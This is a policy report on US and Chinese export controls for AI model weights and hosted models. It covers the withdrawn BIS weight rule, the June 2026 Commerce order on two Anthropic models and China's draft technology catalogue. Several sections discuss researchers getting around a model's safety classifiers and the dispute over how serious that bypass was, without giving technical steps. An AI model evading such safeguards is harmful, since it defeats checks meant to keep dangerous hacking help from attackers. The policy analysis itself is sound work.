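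Companies that train models above the threshold rarely publish both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, so outsiders estimate the computation from the chips used. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, after training it on a cluster that began with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and passes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Three months of training would come to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. By the formula, that is equivalent to training a model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens.

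Training compute was already a weaker guide to capability than BIS had assumed. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The rule counts the operations a computer performs, so N is 37 billion. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The model nevertheless competed with much more expensive American ones. A week after the rule took effect, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

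BIS anticipated one way to avoid the count: training a large closed model, then using its answers to train a small one with fewer operations. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's count. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. A small model trained mainly on such data from a closed model above the threshold was therefore also above the threshold.

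### Published weights and the moving threshold

4E091 did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. The benefits it listed included safety research by small independent groups and risk assessments by governments and outside researchers.

BIS also wanted to exempt closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal them, but the wording does this badly. It exempts a model if training it took fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. Suppose the best open model took as little compute to train as DeepSeek-V3. Matching it would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the exclusion would exempt only models trained with fewer than that, which the entry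 didn't cover anyway. A closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and performed worse than the open one would still have needed a licence. Read literally, the exclusion could raise the entry's threshold only if matching the best open model took more operations than that threshold.

The best open models have since come much closer to the closed ones. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within one generation of the American frontier. Moonshot released its weights on 27 July 2026. If BIS had been enforcing 4E091, American developers with older closed models would have had good reason to ask whether the rule still covered those models.

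Many users train open models further. A model derived from published weights stayed exempt from the controls unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control list entry is the binding text.) This was generous, since someone starting from Llama 3.1 would have had to add about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Meta's original training, before the total reached 10²⁶.

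### Models trained abroad on American chips

If a company outside the United States trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too. The EAR covered most chips suitable for such training, because BIS claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A French developer using Nvidia chips in France would have needed a US licence to sell such a model's unpublished weights to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

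On paper, the rule applied even to transfers within China. A Chinese company that had trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Chinese government testing laboratory. It seems very unlikely that Beijing would have accepted this requirement or that BIS would have detected violations. The company could also have escaped the rule at any time by publishing the weights, so a control meant to limit their spread created an incentive to release them.

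### Which evaluators could have had a copy

BIS exempted 18 places besides the United States: ten European Union members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. An organisation headquartered in one of them could receive controlled weights without a licence if it stored them securely. It could keep them in any country except China and others under a US arms embargo. Organisations based anywhere else needed a licence, and BIS would review their applications with a presumption of denial. The list left out Singapore, India, Israel, Switzerland and more than half of the EU's members.

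| Who wants unpublished weights above the line from an American developer | Licence under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| AISI in London | none, with secure storage |
| Singapore office of a Japanese company | none, with secure storage |
| Singapore's government AI safety institute | required, presumption of denial |
| London laboratory owned by a Chinese company | required, presumption of denial |
| Laboratory in Beijing | required, presumption of denial |
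| Chinese citizen on the developer's permanent staff | none |
| Chinese researcher visiting the developer for three months | probably required |

The last two rows differ because BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the exempted places, whatever the employee's nationality. A short-term visitor would probably not have qualified.

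Secure storage would have been expensive. From January 2026, a facility would have had to meet the standard that the American government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and get certified by an outside assessor every year. The rule also required a server area without windows and machines that no other organisation used. A government institute might have met these requirements, but most university laboratories could not have. A British laboratory that fell short could still have applied for a licence, with a presumption of approval.

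Two of the conditions would have affected the tests that most require access to the weights. Any connection fast enough to copy the weights within six months had to run through a narrow interface, such as one for sending prompts. Researchers who study a model's internal workings read out large amounts of data as it runs, so they might have had to redesign their experiments. The institute also had to bar anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military from entering the data centre unescorted, and to vet former employees of Chinese companies more closely.

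The entry did not distinguish between evaluation and commercial use. BIS already had an example of a safety exemption in 4E001, a nearby entry on the control list, which exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from a control on hacking technology.

The rule would have allowed a Beijing laboratory to test American models through hosted access, although American developers often choose to refuse Chinese customers. It would almost certainly have prevented the laboratory from studying the models' weights.

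### The withdrawal

BIS announced the withdrawal on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. This last objection applied to weights as well as chips, because the same list determined who could receive both. But BIS did not argue in the announcement that weights should be exported without restriction, and 13 months later Commerce required a licence for two Anthropic models. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the administration opposed weight controls in principle.

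The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule on model weights and promised a regulation to repeal it. In June, Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official: "Either fix it or don't." She said she would advise people to comply with the rules as published. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS had withdrawn that final rule by 13 March.

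Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Congress could review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the order not to enforce the export rule was reviewable, but that the planned repeal was not yet ready for review. BIS deleted the entry that November. Until then, a cautious lawyer could reasonably have told a developer not to send weights to an institute in Singapore, because the export rule was still on the books even though the government had said it would not enforce it.

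### Do controls on weights work?

The case for controlling closed models is that a single leak is permanent. A 2026 Lawfare article argues against denying models to rivals but concedes that a hostile actor could gain real advantages against banks and infrastructure if the safeguards failed on a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Companies already guard such weights closely for commercial reasons, as BIS acknowledged. The rule would have added a security standard for copies abroad and a veto over transfers to most of the world. The security standard seems more useful, since no company was likely to sell its best weights to a Chinese buyer, but a spy might well try to steal them.

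Lawfare's main objection is that three years of chip controls did not produce a lasting US lead over China, and that the gap narrowed. This does not by itself show that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

Most of the public argument has been about open weights, which 4E091 did not cover. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that controls on them would be porous and ineffective, and might harm American innovation. Enforcing them would be hard. A 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that the French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

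Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, of which there are few. One is before release, when the developer still holds the only copies. BIS could require a licence to publish, but in practice this would restrict American developers and not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.

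Restricting chips is another possible way to limit who can use an open model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, so a user needs at least 13 H100 chips to load it. That is too much for a laptop but within reach of a small company or a well-funded criminal group, and it is far below the limit in the data-centre rule of November 2026. Chip controls can do more to slow the training of the next model than to stop people using one that is already public. Companies that host open models for paying customers can also check who is using them and cut off abusers, but this does not stop users who have their own chips.

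Both governments were considering action by the summer of 2026. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the United States was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, while China was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. A listing would not stop Americans from downloading models that the company releases for free.

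American industry mostly opposed a ban. CEPA describes a joint letter against one from Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies. Many of the signatories sell chips or services to people who run open models, so they had an interest in the outcome. OpenAI signed a few days later, but it mainly sells access to closed models, so self-interest is a weaker explanation for its signature. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also makes a safety case for keeping open models available, partly so that defensive AI tools can spread widely.

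Open weights matter to safety cooperation because they are the only weights that Chinese and American evaluators can get from each other's companies without asking anyone's permission. If publishing weights required a licence, each government could block that access too.

### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish model weights would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

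The closest precedents come from encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export licence, and found the licensing rules an unlawful restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning fits weights less well, since no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them. But researchers publish weights to share results, and other researchers study them.

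Courts have also set requirements for systems that license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed time and must itself go to court to stop a film, and that the court must then rule promptly. In export licensing, by contrast, the exporter has to apply, and ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, although an exporter can still bring a constitutional claim. A presumption of denial, such as the one in 4E091, would make the conflict with *Freedman* worse if BIS ever applied it to publication. In 2025 BIS avoided most of the problem by not controlling published weights.

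Fixed deadlines would also help foreign evaluators, because test results are most useful before the developer releases the model. But a foreign institute could not demand deadlines on First Amendment grounds, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The American developer would have to bring the case.

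## The US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026

Thirteen months after dropping its export control on model weights, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by private letter. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models so they can fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them.

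Officials were uneasy about Glasswing before the June release. It began in April with 12 American companies and soon added about 40 more (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

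### From a phone call to a global shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

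On Friday officials contacted Anthropic and demanded that it fix the bypass or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central requirement, that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

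The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. By 10 pm the company had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the control and whether other developers would receive similar orders (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

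On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements". Fable 5 remained under the original order.

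Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide the next day.

| User and model | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations, Mythos 5 | switched off | available, including to foreign staff | available |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Mythos 5 | licence needed | no licence needed | no licence needed |
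| Anthropic's foreign staff, Fable 5 | licence needed | licence needed | no licence needed |
| Cyber-defence partners abroad, Mythos 5 | licence needed | licence needed | no licence needed, but Anthropic still arranging access with the government |
| General public, Fable 5 | switched off | switched off | available from 1 July |

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X the day after the order, writing that the administration had told Anthropic about the bypass and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

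Anthropic disputes both parts of this account. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything, and that officials demanded in their first call that it take Fable 5 down, without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the bypass as narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws.

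The disagreement is partly about what a safeguard is for. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin for error. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore get an answer that Anthropic meant to block but is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within that margin. A universal bypass would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic said that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

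Anthropic later tested its claim by giving other models the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

These tests are the best public evidence on either side, because they are specific and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them. The government has published nothing comparable. But the tests only cover what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a determined attacker might have obtained more with the same technique. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, and in its first statement it mentioned minor known flaws but not the exploit code. However, Anthropic reports that CAISI, which is part of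 Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists did not share the view that the company had been reckless.

Officials may have had other reasons. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the administration suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

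The sequence in which access returned suggests that both concerns mattered. Access to Mythos 5 returned first, and only for American organisations, which fits a concern about who was using it abroad. Access to Fable 5 returned after Anthropic had blocked the bypass.

Many observers also suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Commerce did treat Anthropic differently from its competitors, though it also pressured at least one of them. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and that OpenAI complied without an export order.

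### Is hosted access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown describes. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS rule that lets the bureau require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

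Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second concern a factual basis. The order's reach is harder to justify, because the rule concerns a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered civilians and businesses in countries such as Canada and Japan. Commerce could answer that a narrower order would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through another country. That is a reasonable worry about a hosted service, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online tool with a military use.

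Brian Egan analyzed the order in Just Security before the letter became public. He expected Commerce to rely on its power to control items that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that "is informed" letters were not new, but he called the breadth of this one unprecedented. He did not address whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the government's case is weak, mainly because users saw only the model's answers and never its weights. The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might qualify for the exclusion for published software because anyone could use it. This seems less persuasive, since the public could send Fable 5 questions but Anthropic never published the software itself.

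Commerce gets a more sympathetic hearing from Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, who calls its authority "plausible". He thinks the answer depends on what exactly the government is controlling:

- The weights are the easiest case, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who can reach them.
- Outputs that help someone develop controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks might count as technology.
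- A ban on all access needs a further step. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the controlled outputs, so that only a complete ban would work.

On this reasoning, the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. If it was as narrow as Anthropic maintains, a complete ban is hard to defend. The Harvard Law Review essay adds two objections to the argument based on outputs. First, Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention outputs or any controlled item they would help develop. Second, the outputs Commerce feared did not yet exist when it issued the order, so at most it was restricting potential access to them, which BIS itself says is not a release.

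The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, ECRA requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the company relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser writes that the same doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little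 for a court to block.

The objections seem stronger than the government's case when applied to ordinary users, but weaker when applied to foreign staff who handle the weights. This made no practical difference in June, because Anthropic risked prosecution if it refused the order. It objected publicly but complied within five hours. A foreign institute that tests American models through hosted access can therefore lose that access within hours, whatever a court later decides. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that BIS could also restrict models from other companies that stayed out of the voluntary system of early government access that Trump ordered in June.

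### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded a broader promise from Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments:

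- It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for it.
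- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had for nearly two years let the US government test its models before release. It is hard to tell how much of it was a condition for lifting the controls.

The commitments closely match the three kinds of safety cooperation: testing, incident reporting and joint research. However, all the government partners are American. Anthropic says it hopes the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but it promises nothing to any foreign institute.

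Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, but Anthropic designed this one just after losing that argument, and Commerce has not said it will use the scale. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government.

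### Foreign researchers inside American laboratories

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use either model, even to repair it. The second letter allowed them to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but not Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Commerce wanted Anthropic to fix. Rozenshtein had warned on 15 June that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to make the repair.

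The extent of any resulting delay is not documented. Anthropic finished the new classifier before the controls ended and did not mention a delay in its account. It could have given the work to American staff, and it could have built and tested some of the classifier without Fable 5.

Rozenshtein's larger fear is that such controls would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign talent. Eighteen days was too short a time to test this, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A laboratory that builds such controls to protect itself from the next letter could easily use them to keep a visiting Chinese researcher away from a model, even when no order requires it.

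### Foreign testers

AISI, the British institute, helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release, alongside the American government and private organisations. Commerce did not require a licence for this at the time. From 12 June AISI would have needed one to send Fable 5 even a single prompt, because the order had no safety exemption and applied to an allied government's testers as it did to anyone else abroad.

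It is less clear whether AISI lost any tests. Anthropic did not mention an interruption to British testing in either of its statements. In the second, it said that CAISI had tested the new safeguards but did not mention AISI. This could be because only Americans could take part while the controls were in force, or because Anthropic wanted to cite the agency whose department had issued the order.

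The British case shows how much the timing of a control matters. Testers who finish before the release can still report what they found, but they cannot check whether a later repair works. In June, the repair most needed an independent check.

### Cyber-defence partners abroad

The order most clearly harmed foreign members of Glasswing. They lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June with everyone else, and the approval of 26 June covered only American organisations. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. Defenders abroad therefore went without the model for longer than American ones. The reported bypass did not concern them, because it affected Fable 5's safeguards and they were using Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design.

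Axios says the loss "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, and CEPA argues that the order hurt defenders, though it was meant to stop attackers. Neither gives an example of an attack that Mythos 5 would have prevented. Partners could still use Anthropic's older models, so the order probably delayed some repairs without stopping them.

A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, several weeks before the order, the government had asked the company to cut off one foreign organisation, a global telecommunications firm, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. That request concerned a suspected link to China and affected only that firm, whereas the June order cut off all foreign organisations.

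### Reporting flaws, and trust among allies

The shutdown began when Amazon, as a responsible tester should, reported a flaw to Anthropic. Within days Anthropic had lost its two best products. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to recalls. The incentive is real, but so far Anthropic has moved towards more openness. After the order it promised the government faster reports and opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5. It did so under pressure, so its response is weak evidence of how a company would treat a flaw that only its own staff know about. A company worried about recalls has the least reason to share such a flaw with a foreign government, because it has no duty to report to one.

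Allied governments may also rely less on American models. Rasser writes that many were already hedging against that dependence, and that they increasingly regard American export controls as a weapon. Christakis, a law professor, disagrees in his opinion piece *The Anthropic episode* with those who saw the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The order's history supports him, since nothing in it suggests that Lutnick had allies in mind. But an institute in London or Paris would lose access regardless of the intent.

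### What the order meant for China

Lutnick named China among the countries whose military intelligence might obtain the models, but the order applied to every country. It had little effect on people in China because Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products there, so Chinese safety institutes lost no authorised access. The order did add a barrier for Chinese citizens working in American laboratories who were not permanent residents.

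Most of the documented losses therefore fell on Americans and their allies, and the case gives almost no direct evidence about cooperation with China. It does show that in an emergency Washington cut off its closest testing partner, AISI, with the same order that shut out Chinese military intelligence. A Chinese institute that negotiated access to an American model would have to expect to be treated at least as harshly, and it would probably wait longer than Anthropic's allied partners to regain access.

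## China's export catalogue: from TikTok's algorithm to large models

China's export catalogue has a prohibited list and a restricted list. Companies may freely export any technology that is on neither list, but they must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. Many of the early entries concerned farming, metals and traditional medicine, and few people abroad paid attention to them until August 2020, when Beijing revised the catalogue during a dispute over TikTok.

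### TikTok's algorithm

President Trump signed an order on 6 August 2020 that would have banned dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, after 45 days. Eight days later he gave the company 90 days to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were negotiating to buy it on 28 August, when China's commerce and science ministries published the first revision of the catalogue since 2008.

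The new restricted items included technology for pushing personalised information to users based on data analysis. That describes TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which picks the next video and is the main reason people keep watching. The next day Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that ByteDance should carefully consider whether to suspend its talks. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules.

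The revision changed 53 entries across many industries, so officials cannot have written all of it in the three weeks after Trump's first order. But they chose when to publish it, and they included an entry that covered TikTok's algorithm, the most valuable part of the sale. Beijing could now block the algorithm's transfer without forbidding the sale itself.

American courts blocked Trump's ban, and President Biden revoked it in 2021. The order to sell and the catalogue entry both remained in force. In March 2023, as the US government again considered forcing a sale, MOFCOM said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need its approval. The following year, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of the app or have it removed from American app stores. The law also barred the old and new owners from continuing to cooperate on the recommendation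 algorithm, so both governments now had a legal claim over it.

The two governments settled the matter in September 2025 at trade talks in Madrid. A senior Chinese internet regulator said the agreement included licensing the algorithm. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, and a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent now runs TikTok for American users. ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of selling it, and the joint venture retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. Oracle also helps review the source code.

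Oracle's role is the most interesting part for safety cooperation. An American company examines, on computers in the United States, an algorithm whose export China restricts. This is close to what an outside evaluator of a Chinese model would want, and it shows that Beijing can agree to such an arrangement. But the arrangement took more than five years and the attention of two presidents. China was also under threat of losing TikTok's American market, and a foreign safety institute has no comparable leverage.

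### The order to undo the Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as research or programming with little supervision. A Chinese team launched it in March 2025 and later moved the company's headquarters to Singapore. At the end of 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than two billion dollars. MOFCOM said in January 2026 that it would check whether the purchase complied with China's rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. On 27 April China blocked the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University.

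The catalogue's role is less certain. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an unofficial news tracker, reports that the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, relied on the rules for security reviews of foreign investment, the export catalogue and the rules on sending data abroad. It also reports that the agency found Manus had developed its core technology in China and had not finished separating the Singapore company from its Chinese affiliates.

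If that account is right, Chinese export law can still apply to a company that has moved its headquarters abroad. Technology developed in China counts as Chinese, so a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one can still be an export from China. A foreign laboratory seeking to do safety research with such a company would have to check where development began as well as where the company is registered.

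### Closed-door talks, June and July 2026

Chinese officials began meeting the country's leading AI companies in June 2026 to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that MOFCOM led the talks, joined by the planning agency, and that the companies included ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only published text at that stage was an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars.

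The Financial Times reported the talks in July. According to OODA Loop's summary of the story, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, two people involved said the ministry had discussed limiting transfers of important training data abroad and foreign users' downloads of model weights. Foreign customers would keep their hosted access. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) adds that the ministry was also consulting semiconductor companies. Reuters reported a broader idea of restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

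The draft that MOFCOM published in October was milder than a ban on foreign downloads. The ministry says it listened to the main companies beforehand, which fits the reports, and they may have talked it out of the stricter options. They had a lot to lose, as the country's open models have been downloaded more than ten billion times worldwide, according to Chinese industry ministry figures in People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

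### What Announcement No. 48 would control

MOFCOM and the science ministry published the draft on 16 October 2026 as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (Announcement No. 48). It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

The details are in an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a guide to the draft, gives the codes and thresholds for several entries, and Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives the wording of two of the bans. Each code ends in J for *jinzhi* (prohibited) or X for *xianzhi* (restricted).

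| AI technology in the draft | Proposed status | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest or best models (266504X) | restricted | models that meet any one of three tests |
| Advanced agents (266505X) | restricted | systems that break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools |
| AI chips (266506X) | restricted | chip design at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
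| Computing clusters (266507X) | restricted | technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Vulnerability discovery | restricted | use of AI to help find software flaws |
| Models trained on "core data" (266501J) | prohibited | models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service |
| Agents for sensitive state work | prohibited | high-performance agents specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
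| Malicious code | prohibited | use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's Data Security Law of 2021, which defines it as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Outsiders could rarely tell whether a model had been trained on core data, but its developer should know. A cautious developer might decline to share a model because its training data included a single government dataset.

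The thresholds for agents are easy to check, but developers can easily stay below them. An agent with 199 tools can do about as much as one with 200, and software often lets the user add more. The thresholds are a weak guide to whether an agent is dangerous, although they give companies a clear limit to plan for. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) similarly says of the whole draft that companies expanding abroad could face restrictions with clearer definitions.

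### Three tests for a large model

The restriction covers any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or has abilities at a "globally leading level". A note in the annex defines "globally leading level" as ranking in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

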